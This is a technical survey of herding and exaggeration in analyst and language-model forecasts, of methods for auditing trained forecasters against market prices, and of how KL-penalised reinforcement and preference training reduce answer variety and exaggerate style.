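Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, counted an earnings forecast as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer were more likely to make bold forecasts, and those who covered many industries were less likely to. Bold forecasts were more accurate than the others.

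This doesn't contradict the evidence of exaggeration, because bold forecasts may come from analysts with better information. Suppose two forecasters in example B have signals with errors of 3.3 and 30. Their honest forecasts have expected squared errors of about 10 and 90. If the better-informed forecaster exaggerates by 20%, their expected squared error rises only to about 13, so they are still far more accurate than the other forecaster, despite being bolder and exaggerating more.

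According to Marinovic and colleagues, Lamont (2002) also found that older and more established economic forecasters make more extreme forecasts, but that their forecasts were less accurate. Age therefore seems to go with boldness in both professions, but boldness is a sign of better information only among analysts. Both results go against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that people become more cautious as their careers progress.

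### Why "herding" and "anti-herding" can both be right

Researchers disagree partly because they study different products. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, examined recommendations to buy or sell shares. These have no numerical outcome to test them against, so they used share prices instead. Prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved towards it. They interpret this as a sign that investors allow for herding. The study covered about 5,714 companies between 1993 and 2005, according to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011).

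Analysts could well herd in their recommendations and exaggerate in their earnings forecasts. But the price test is less direct than the error tests. A recommendation that moves towards the consensus may have a smaller effect on prices just because it repeats what investors already know.

Researchers also use "herding" in a relative sense, to mean staying closer to the consensus than other analysts do. If the honest forecast is 5 and two analysts report 6 and 8, the first herds compared with the second, but both exaggerate. Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, which is compatible with Bernhardt and colleagues' finding that analysts as a whole overshoot it.

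Analysts can also have an incentive to herd without their forecasts being herded. *Do financial analysts herd?* uses a model in which adding forecasters narrows the spread of forecasts only if each forecaster gains by being close to the others. It finds strong evidence of this incentive in I/B/E/S, the database of analyst forecasts that Zitzewitz used. Suppose the evidence supports 5, but an overconfident analyst believes the answer is 9 and forecasts 7 to be closer to colleagues. The analyst has responded to an incentive to herd, but the forecast is still exaggerated.

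Averaging forecasts before testing them can reverse the result. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news while the consensus underreacts. Honest forecasters can also produce a consensus that underreacts, because each gives weight to what everyone knows, and the average then counts that shared information too heavily and the private signals too little. With ten honest forecasters and independent signals in example B, the correlation between forecast and error is zero for each forecaster but −0.82 for the average, so a tester who looked only at the average would conclude that all ten were herding.

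### Auditing a trained model

A developer has an advantage over economists, who can't run an analyst's career again under different incentives. A developer can compare the model before and after training on the same questions:

1. Choose questions that resolved after both versions' training data ends.
2. Record the baseline, with the time, just before each forecast. Give both versions the same evidence, for example by saving a set of search results.
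3. Sample several forecasts from each version on each question and average them to reduce noise.
4. For each version, regress the outcome minus the baseline on the forecast minus the baseline, allowing for a constant bias.
5. Calculate margins of error by event, so that ten questions about one election don't count as ten independent tests.

The saved evidence matters in the third step. If the model runs a new search for each sample, the samples rest on different information, and their average can look herded for the same reason that a consensus of honest analysts does. In that case, the developer should test single forecasts and compare how noisy they are before and after training.

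A slope of 1 means the model's disagreements with the baseline are the right size. The next table shows what to expect from 1,000 independent questions. Half are like example A, and half are its mirror image, with a price of 0.40 and an honest belief of 0.30.

| Report on questions like example A | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (herding) | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 (honest) | 1.0 | 0.14 |
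| 0.80 (exaggeration) | 0.5 | 0.07 |

A thousand questions are enough to detect either bias. With only 100, the standard errors would be about three times as large, so the test would barely detect the exaggeration and would probably miss the herding.

#### Learning or exaggeration

The average distance from the baseline can't replace the slope, because a model that learns to use evidence better should also disagree with the baseline more. Suppose half of a set of questions have a true chance of 0.70 and the other half 0.54. Before training, a model can't tell the two kinds apart, so it honestly reports 0.62 for all of them. After training, it can, and it reports 0.70 and 0.54. If the baseline is a price of 0.60, the model's average distance from it rises from 0.02 to 0.08, even though the model isn't exaggerating.

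#### Showing and hiding the baseline

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that the effect of herding among analysts is hard to isolate because researchers need to know what analysts would have forecast independently. With a model, the developer can ask each question twice, with and without the baseline in the prompt.

A model that moves towards the baseline after seeing it isn't necessarily herding, since a market price contains useful information. If a model reports 0.80 without the price and 0.70 after seeing a price of 0.60, the second forecast is honest if such events happen 70% of the time. The forecasts made without the price are most useful for detecting copying. If the model always repeats the price it sees, the regression can't produce a slope, but the developer can test whether the forecasts made without the price predict how outcomes differ from the price. If they do, the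 model has useful information that it leaves out when it sees the price.

#### Biases that cancel

A single slope can hide opposite biases on different questions. Group-relative training can cause such biases when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model's honest belief is 0.70 but it reports 0.80 on two questions, one with a price of 0.60 and the other with a price of 0.90. It exaggerates on the first and herds on the second. Over equal numbers of both kinds of question and their mirror images, the slope is 0.8, which looks like mild exaggeration on every question.

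Splitting the questions by price would reveal both biases. It would be a mistake to split them by how far the model's estimate is from the price, because the largest gaps contain the most noise and will look exaggerated even if the model has neither bias.

#### Lost detail

A model can also pass the correlation test while discarding information. For example, the forecasters described earlier who reveal only whether their signal was above or below the consensus are less accurate than honest forecasters, even though their errors are uncorrelated with their forecasts. So the developer should compare the two versions' Brier scores or squared errors as well as their slopes.

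## Language-model forecasters and the consensus

A trained model that repeats the market price may have learned to do so from the reward, or may have done so before training. Most of the evidence from language models concerns the second possibility, because researchers who train models on outcomes usually withhold the price. Language models move towards a consensus they can see even when no forecasting reward has favoured agreement.

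### Forecasting with and without the price

Afifi and colleagues compared trained and untrained models both ways. They collected 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions for training and 265 for testing, all priced between 0.10 and 0.90 at the forecast date. Their 35-billion-parameter model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data before submitting a probability. Filters blocked prediction-market sites and anything published after the forecast date. The Brier reward didn't depend on the market, and the researchers hid the price-lookup tools from the model throughout training.

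With the price hidden, the trained model scored 0.254 on the test questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other frontier models. All five forecast poorly, doing worse than a constant answer of 0.50, which would score 0.250, and worse than the market, which scored 0.189.

With the price tools available, every model, trained or not, scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. On the same questions, withholding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the 35-billion-parameter model's by about 0.04, both before and after training. These differences are several times larger than any measured training effect, so which model sees the price can reverse a comparison between two forecasters.

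The reward can't explain this convergence, because the untrained models converged too and the trained model had no access to the price tools during training. The model also seems to have benefited from the price about as much after outcome training as before.

However, Afifi and colleagues infer convergence from scores, not from the distance between each forecast and the price. Their own model may not have converged far. Subtracting 0.04 from its score of 0.254 gives about 0.214, near the worst end of the band. In one published transcript from the evaluation with prices available, the model never called the price tools.

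### Why matching the market's score doesn't prove copying

Write d for the model's forecast minus the price. Let s be the slope from the regression in the previous section, fitted without a constant, so that s = 1 means the model's disagreements are the right size. Then

model's Brier score − market's Brier score = average of d² × (1 − 2s)

The two scores are equal if the model always copies the price or if s is one half, which means its disagreements with the price are twice as large as they should be. In example A, where the price is 0.60 and the honest belief is 0.70, reports of 0.60 and 0.80 have the same expected score. An honest forecaster who knows the price and has any useful information beyond it should beat the market.

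A model that has seen the market price and still does worse than the market therefore has a slope below one half. Its problem is exaggeration or noise, not herding. If the model hasn't seen the price, a low slope may mean only that the price reflects information the model lacks, and the model's forecasts can still be honest.

### When copying the price is correct

An honest forecaster that sees a good price will often move most of the way to it. Suppose a model's own research suggests 0.80 and the price is 0.60. Over many such questions, the model's estimates typically miss the true chance by 0.20 and the price misses it by 0.10, with independent errors. The best combination weights each estimate by one over its squared error, so the price gets four fifths of the weight. The honest forecast is therefore 0.64, which gives up 0.16 of the model's 0.20 disagreement with the price.

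The correctly combined forecast improves on the price's expected Brier score by only 0.002, and detecting that advantage at twice its standard error would take nearly 2,000 independent questions. Even a forecaster that used the price perfectly would probably not beat the market reliably on 265 questions.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, deliberately puts the price in the prompt. The agent keeps a running summary of its evidence and a probability that it updates as it searches. Adding the price substantially improved its forecasts on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Murphy reports the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), where higher is better. On 200 such questions, the agent scored 83.8 and the price alone scored 81.5. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it came entirely from one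 of the two dates tested.

Without the running summary, the agent scored 78.9, worse than the price in its prompt. Its five attempts at each question also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.094 compared with 0.030. This suggests that it was departing from the price for no good reason and staying closer would have helped.

### False analyst ratings

Copying is harder to defend when the opinion is poor or false. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 19 language models 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies. The first sentence of each report rates the share as bullish, neutral or bearish. The models gave their own rating after reading each of three versions of the report: the original, one without the rating sentence, and one with a false rating in its place. The table shows five of the models. Its last column is calculated from the other columns.

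| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating removed | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Agrees with false rating | Answers changed by false rating, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 57.3% | 78.0% | 55.9% | 13% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 0% |

Most of the agreement in the first column comes from the rest of the report, which argues for the analyst's rating, rather than from copying the rating itself. The false ratings are a better test of copying. With the rating removed, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports, so a false rating could have matched the answer it gave without one on at most 12.6%. When a false rating was included, GPT-5's answer matched it on 33.5% of reports, so the false rating must have changed the answer on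 at least 20.9%. Gemma 7B's figures are compatible with no effect.

Across all 19 models, average agreement with false ratings was 38%, although Hu and Zhao's text gives about 30%. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. None of the models is newer than 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

These analysts' ratings weren't informative, so a model had little reason to give them weight, even if it didn't know that a rating was false. Judged against later share returns, the analysts were right 33.1% of the time. Hu and Zhao classed 40% of the outcomes as neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would have done better.

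With the genuine rating shown, nearly all the models were about as accurate as the analysts. Removing it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 33.0% to 33.6% but lowered that of several smaller models by about six percentage points. Hu and Zhao then deleted every sentence containing a strongly subjective word, which brought all the models to between 32% and 38%. Since even the best result is below 40%, the experiment is much better evidence that models copy than of how much copying hurts accuracy.

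Hu and Zhao also used direct preference optimization to train several open models to prefer reasoning that ignored the analyst. They report less herding and better accuracy. But they produced the preferred examples by telling a model the actual market result and asking for reasoning that led to it, so the accuracy gain may come from training on outcomes.

### Anchoring earnings forecasts to the consensus

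In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models read US companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share, a quantity, as in example B. The prompt always included the analysts' consensus. In the direct version, the model gave its own figure and could depart from the consensus if the report supported a change. In the anchored version, the model gave an adjustment to the consensus and was instructed to keep it close to zero unless the evidence was strong.

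| | Direct | Anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts inside the range of analysts' forecasts | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Average percentile among the analysts | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Lowest and highest model averages | 36.6 and 49.3 | 29.5 and 75.3 |

Anchoring the models to the same number made their forecasts look more like analysts' forecasts, but the models adjusted that number differently, and their average positions spread further apart.

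The anchored forecasts were also less accurate, with mean absolute error rising by 10.8. If that figure is in dollars per share, a few extreme cases seem to dominate it. The prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so the error of a model that obeyed could exceed the consensus error by at most 3. The consensus must then have missed by at least 7.8 more than the direct forecasts on average.

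Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to extreme cases. Anchoring barely changed how often the models beat the median analyst (up 1.2 percentage points, not significant), but they beat the best analyst 7.4 points less often. As in the contests described earlier, a forecast near the centre of a crowd is rarely the closest, so the drop against the best analyst doesn't necessarily mean that typical accuracy fell. The anchored prompt told models to stay near the consensus, so the experiment measures the effect of that instruction, not how much models herd without it.

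### Forecasters trained without the market's score

Models trained on outcomes still tend to do worse than the market, but they may still add something to it. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, and supplied news headlines with the questions. An average of seven forecasts scored 0.190 on 1,265 test questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market (lower is better).

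Turtel and colleagues then simulated buying one contract per question on whichever side the model's forecast favoured. The bets cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52, after allowing a cent per trade for fees and price movement. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 0.40 and 0.60, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where prices were close to 0 or 1, the bets did no better than chance. The forecasts therefore contained information that was missing from the market prices, but mainly on questions priced near even odds.

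*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* measures distance from other models instead. Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison wrote it with the forecasting company Mantic, and Thinking Machines published it in March 2026. They trained gpt-oss-120b with a Brier reward on about 10,000 questions, giving it research gathered in advance. On questions from a forecasting tournament, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100.

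The trained model's forecasts differed enough from those of other leading models to be useful in combination with them. The best mixture of five forecasts took two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This is evidence that training on outcomes doesn't make all models give the same forecasts. However, the post appears to choose the mixture on the test questions, and the evidence would be stronger if it had used separate ones. The result also doesn't show how far the model's forecasts are from a market price.

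#### Getting closer to the market without herding

Ye and colleagues compared their trained agent with the market by logarithmic score. Their questions come from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an archive for replaying past events that withholds market probabilities from the agent. Before training, the market's average advantage over the agent was 0.726, almost the same as its advantage over a forecaster that gives every option equal probability. Training cut the market's advantage to 0.399. The market typically gave the eventual outcome about 2.1 times as much probability as the agent did before training, and about 1.5 times as much afterward.

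If the market's probabilities were exactly right, this gap would equal the KL divergence between the market's forecast and the model's. A model can therefore move closer to the market by becoming more accurate, even without access to market prices. So a developer can't conclude that a model has learned to herd just because it is closer to the market after training.

Ye and colleagues also separated finding evidence from using it, by giving different models the same saved sets of articles. Training improved the multi-outcome Brier score by about 0.06 when the articles were held fixed. Switching to the articles found by the trained agent, while keeping the same model to read them, improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So the trained model was closer to the truth mainly because it was better at turning evidence into probabilities.

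#### A reward that ignores outcomes

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the result closest to the market. Its 35-billion-parameter agent scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions from around the start of September 2026, while the market scored 0.134. The paper reports the difference as an alpha of −0.012, compared with −0.087 for the same model before training. If the agent's forecasts typically differed from the market price by 0.15, the standard error of alpha would be about 0.01, so the remaining gap could be chance.

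This agent was trained on a judge model's scores rather than on outcomes. The judge, which never learned how the events turned out, scored the agent's searches, its use of evidence and the reasons for its probabilities. This resembles rewarding a forecaster for looking well informed, which can favour herding. But the judge could read the evidence and reasoning and didn't have to infer them from the forecast, so the usual argument for herding applies less directly.

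After training, the agent still gave forecasts with more than 90% confidence about as often as the untrained model did. These made up 21% of its forecasts, and all 26 were correct. An agent that searches the live web may come across betting odds, so a score this close to the market's could partly reflect copying them.

#### How far these forecasts are from the price

The earlier formula gives a rough minimum for how far each model's forecasts typically were from the price. If a model's disagreements with the price didn't point the wrong way on average, its root-mean-square distance from the price must be at least the square root of its shortfall.

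| Forecaster | Brier score | Market's Brier score | Minimum typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afifi and colleagues, price hidden | 0.254 | 0.189 | 0.25 |
| Turtel and colleagues | 0.190 | 0.151 | 0.20 |
| Chai and colleagues | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.11 |

None of these models was simply repeating the price. But the scores don't show the slope, so they can't distinguish a model that is missing information from one that exaggerates what it has. They also can't rank the models fairly, because the questions differed. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid such rankings in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, citing an audit that found papers often leave out important details of how the agents were run.

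### Hiding the price and adding it back

A developer who wants a model to contribute something new can hide the price during training and combine the model's forecast with the price afterwards. Otherwise the model can easily score well by copying the price, which in example A gives up only 0.01 in expected Brier score. With the price hidden, the model can improve its score only through research and better judgement.

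The combined forecast is

price + w × (model's forecast − price)

and the best weight w is the slope s, which a developer can estimate from resolved questions. For example, suppose the forecasts of Turtel and colleagues' model were typically 0.25 from the price. Its shortfall of 0.039 would then imply a slope of about 0.19. Moving 19% of the way from the price to the model's forecast would give an expected score of about 0.149, compared with the market's 0.151. A model that is much worse than the market on its own can still improve on it slightly.

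This remedy has drawbacks. Until the developer adds the market price back, the model's own forecasts are worse, by 0.04 to 0.075 in Afifi and colleagues' tests. Removing the rating from the analyst reports likewise made several smaller models less accurate. Much of the model's training also goes into learning to find information that the market price already reflects.

Estimating the weight also requires many resolved questions. In the example, its standard error would be about 0.04 with 1,265 questions but 0.16 with 100, which is nearly as large as the weight. A single weight for all questions may be too crude, because Turtel and colleagues' model was useful mainly when the market forecast was uncertain. Separate weights for different price ranges would fit better but would need even more questions.

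Hiding the price completely is also hard, because news articles quote betting odds. Murphy's approach of putting the price in the prompt avoids these problems and lets the model give the market more or less weight on each question. But the developer can then no longer easily tell how much of the forecast comes from the model rather than the market.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to change only whether the reward compares the model with the market. The closest experiments, by Ye and colleagues and by Bereket and Leskovec, changed only whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Using market prices instead of outcomes as training labels wouldn't isolate the effect of the comparison, because it changes what the model is trained to predict. Afifi and colleagues changed whether models could see the market price during testing, but their reward never involved the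 market.

Under GRPO, training a model on its Brier score produces the same updates as training it on its improvement over the market's Brier score, so comparing the two would reveal nothing. A more useful experiment would show every model the market price and vary only the reward. The reward could be the Brier score for one model, a fixed amount for beating the price for a second, and trading profit at a fixed price for a third. In example A, the theory predicts that the first model will report 0.70, the second will have no preference among reports above 0.60, and the third will report 1.00. The untrained model would need to take the same tests, because it may already herd or exaggerate.

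## What preference and reasoning training does to a model's variety and style

A forecast can miss in only two directions relative to a baseline, so one slope summarises most of a reward's effect on it. Written answers need three separate measurements: how much a model's own answers vary, how far its output distribution has moved from the reference policy, and how similar its answers are to those of other models. A model can lose nearly all its variety by settling on an answer that the reference policy already gave often. This form of mode collapse makes the model look close to the reference policy by one measure and far from it by another.

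### Three measurements

Suppose a prompt has four good answers, and the reference policy gives A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. The table compares four models that training might produce. Variety is the chance that two answers from the same model differ, and KL is the divergence that training usually penalizes to keep a model close to the reference policy.

| Trained model | Variety | KL from the reference (nats) | Chance of matching a random reference answer |
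|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.70 | 0 | 30% |
| Always A | 0 | 0.92 | 40% |
| Always D | 0 | 2.30 | 10% |
| A quarter of each | 0.75 | 0.12 | 25% |

The model that always gives A matches a random reference answer 40% of the time, which is more often than two random reference answers match each other. Someone reading its answers one at a time would see only the reference policy's most common answer. Yet its distribution has moved more than seven times as far from the reference policy's as that of the model with the most variety.

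Neither column predicts how similar two models are. A model that always gives the same answer has zero variety, but two such models agree every time if both give A and never agree if one gives A and the other gives B.

For problems with right and wrong answers, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that counting the distinct correct answers in a batch mixes variety with accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four solutions averages 1.35 distinct correct solutions in eight samples. A model that is always right but uses one solution 90% of the time and another 10% averages 1.57. So they instead measure the chance that two *correct* answers differ, which is 0.75 for the first model and 0.18 for the second.

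Differences in wording are a poor measure of how varied a model's strategies are. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found that randomness in a model's word choices did not reflect how many strategies it used or how many extra problems it solved when given more attempts.

### Why a closeness penalty doesn't guarantee variety

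Under the closeness penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) (see the section on win rates). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to work out how much variety the best policy has.

#### Equal rewards keep the old proportions

If two answers earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both of their probabilities by the same number. An answer that the reference policy gives 15 times as often as the other stays 15 times as common, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make rare correct answers more common relative to frequent correct ones.

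*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the ideal policy when answers are simply right or wrong. As β approaches zero, this policy approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers removed. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives three correct answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and is wrong the other half. The ideal policy gives them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. It loses no variety among the correct answers, so the formula alone can't explain why models trained on right-or-wrong rewards lose so much variety.

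#### Small reward gaps grow

When a judge scores answers instead of a right-or-wrong check, two good answers rarely earn exactly the same reward. Suppose the judge gives A, B and C a win rate of 50% and D a win rate of 60%. The next table shows how often the best policy gives D, which the model gave 10% of the time before training. The last column uses the reverse penalty, KL(reference policy ‖ trained model).

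| β | D's share, usual penalty | D's share, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 91% |
| 0.001 | almost exactly 100% | 99% |

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 10⁴³. The reversed penalty only slows the collapse here, although many researchers expect it to preserve variety.

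The value of β also determines which answer the model collapses onto. D overtakes A when β falls below 0.1/log(4), or about 0.072. Above that value, the best policy still favours the reference's common answer. Well below it, the policy almost always gives the judge's choice. A developer who tunes β to get more variety may only be switching between these two answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the reference policy could give keeps a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets this condition, but no user would ever see it.

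#### Dropping answers costs little

The usual penalty averages over the answers the trained model gives, so, as Lambert explains, it applies only where the model places probability. An answer the model has stopped giving adds nothing to the average.

Suppose the model cuts D from 10% to 0.01% and raises the others in proportion. The usual KL is about 0.105 nats, and it stays there if D falls to one in a million. The reversed KL is 0.60 nats when D is at 0.01% and 1.06 when D is at one in a million, and it keeps growing as D gets rarer.

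The penalty is small even for total collapse. Always giving A has a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the reference model, so at β = 0.001 the penalty is about 0.0009. If concentrating on A made the model right one more time in a thousand, the gain would outweigh the penalty.

Dymetman shows how this trade-off can arise when a model can't represent the ideal policy. His toy model writes three-symbol sequences, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. It chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so the easiest way to produce a correct sequence is to repeat one symbol three times. With the penalty weight β at 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences. At 0.1, it put 97% on just one. The same model could represent a policy with much better coverage, but only 39% of that policy's sequences were correct, so the model had to give up either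 variety or accuracy. A less restricted model, which could have represented the ideal policy, also collapsed when the penalty was weak.

#### Measuring both directions

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both divergences in a real model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on mathematics until its score on competition problems was about to fall, made that version the reference policy, and continued training with penalties of different sizes (β). With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1.0, the score stopped falling but also stopped improving. After 100 steps, a larger β had greatly reduced the usual KL but had a much weaker effect on the reversed KL. A developer who saw the penalty term shrink could have concluded that the model was staying close to its reference, while it was still dropping many of the reference's answers.

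### How common answers crowd out rare ones

If the ideal policy keeps equally correct answers in proportion, why does training so often fail to? Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the path that training takes. The model reinforces an answer only when it samples it, so common answers get more reinforcement than rare ones with the same reward. In their simplified model, the gap between two answers' log probabilities changes at a rate of

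(probability × advantage of the first) − (probability × advantage of the second)

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer 60%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but A's score rises three times as fast as B's. Running their equation forward without a penalty gives these results.

| Accuracy | Share of A | Share of B | Variety among correct answers |
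|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 0.08 |

A gained nearly all the improvement in accuracy. In this example the ratio grows more slowly as errors disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero, and a closeness penalty pulls it back towards 3 to 1. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation. But the penalty's pull is weak when β is small, and in real training, once B is rare enough to be missing from most groups of samples, training can seldom reinforce it.

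GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same loss of variety in a very simple test. They asked a three-billion-parameter model to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded it for printing either number. They repeated the training at several penalty strengths. With the ordinary reward, the model ended up printing a single number in all but one run, usually 1, which the starting model already printed more often.

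### Solution collapse in reasoning training

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this on realistic problems. They built ModeBench, a set of five kinds of task with several correct solutions each: colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients for a snack. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses, so the measurement doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of whether two answers differ.

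The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three algorithms, running each five times. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way; after training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation that causes overconfident forecasts, so that division can't be the main reason variety fell.

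The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and didn't depend on a reference policy or a judge. Mode collapse can therefore occur without a comparative reward.

The collapse also reduced what the model could learn next, because more groups of answers were all right or all wrong and so gave no training signal. For a smaller model with half a billion parameters, only 14% of groups contained both right and wrong answers on graph colouring, and only 1.5% did on Python.

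#### Keeping variety with a stronger penalty

Using the smaller model, d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared closeness penalties, with β from 0.001 to 0.3, with a method that replays past solutions (described below). The table shows results for the largest penalty on two of the tasks. Success means that at least one of eight answers is correct.

| Task | Variety, penalty | Success, penalty | Variety, replay | Success, replay |
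|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients | 0.93 | 83% | 0.56 | 80% |
| Algebra | 0.10 | 21% | 0.04 | 82% |

On the ingredients task, the penalty kept more variety without reducing success, because the starting model already gave varied answers (0.91) and staying close to it preserved them. In algebra, the same penalty kept slightly more variety than replay but limited success to 21%. On graph colouring, no penalty strength matched replay. A closeness penalty can preserve only the variety the reference policy already has, and it also preserves that policy's mistakes.

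#### Concentration in larger models

Seven commercial and open models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were right about 99% of the time on the first three difficulty levels. Their average variety was 0.23, compared with 0.57 for the most varied of the small models, which solved 27% of the problems. On one set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly all 1,024 times, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. When asked 512 times for Python solutions, it produced between one and four distinct results on problems that have several hundred.

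Repeated sampling therefore won't reliably recover the missing solutions. But these figures don't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because d'Aliberti and colleagues couldn't test the same models before training.

### When accuracy collapses too

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that losing variety eventually destroys accuracy as well, so it can harm even users who want one correct answer. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five common recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose under every recipe and later dropped abruptly.

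They count two solutions as the same strategy if training updates tend to make both more likely or both less likely. On a standard set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognisable methods of solution. In their theory, training concentrates probability on one strategy, but solving varied problems requires several, so accuracy must eventually fall. They also show that a fixed penalty can't prevent this concentration when one strategy's reward is far enough ahead, which is the same amplification of reward gaps described above.

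One paper proposes a warning signal that developers can compute during training. It compares the directions in which a group of sampled answers would push the model. The signal is 1 if the directions are unrelated and rises as they line up. In the paper's GRPO run, it crossed the alarm level of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

The drop in accuracy is well supported, but its cause is less certain. In the ModeBench experiments, variety often fell while accuracy held steady or improved, so losing solutions doesn't always make a model fail. The two studies also measure different things. A model could lose many colourings of a graph and still have every method it needs. However, a single ModeBench run does resemble the collapse that Huang, Xu and Li describe. In that run, a seven-billion-parameter model's success in algebra rose from 23% to 37%, then fell to zero and stayed there.

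### Training a model on its own typical answers

Some training compares a model with a copy of itself that has extra information. In self-distillation, the version that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, the copy receives one of the model's own correct answers before it scores a new answer. The model then learns to give answers to which the copy assigns high probability.

This reward depends on a comparison, and it favours conformity. A common solution is more likely to be the example given to the copy, which then scores similar answers higher. Correct answers no longer earn equal rewards, so even the ideal policy produces common solutions more often. In a small simulation with two equally good groups of actions, GRPO with any closeness penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation kept only one at every penalty strength.

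They also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to find paths through graphs with both short and long routes to the target. Self-distilled models did well on a single attempt but gained little from more. On a harder test with some routes blocked, they failed completely. Adding a reward for taking a different route from the other sampled answers made GRPO's solutions noticeably more varied.

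### Do different models give the same answers?

Studies disagree about whether different models converge, partly because they use different kinds of prompt. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models collapse onto different solutions, and that mixing answers from two models covered more solutions than using either model alone. The combined forecasts in the previous section also benefited from differences between models.

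Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported the opposite for open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 such requests from real users and found that each model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors fell into two main groups, a large one that called time a river and a smaller one that called it a weaver.

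These results can both be true. A graph has many equally good colourings, so small differences between starting models can determine which one comes to dominate. For metaphors, the models learned from many of the same texts, and developers may train them with judges that favour similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* can't separate these causes because it studied finished models. It did find that judge models matched people's ratings less closely where people disagreed, which is where a single standard of quality is least appropriate.

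### Exaggerated style

If a judge slightly prefers some feature of an answer, training can push that feature much further than readers want. Suppose the reference policy gives long and short answers equally often, and readers prefer the long one in 55% of direct comparisons. A long answer then wins 52.5% of its comparisons with the reference policy, and a short one wins 47.5%. The best policy gives the long answer 62% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.01, although readers would choose the short answer in 45% of direct comparisons.

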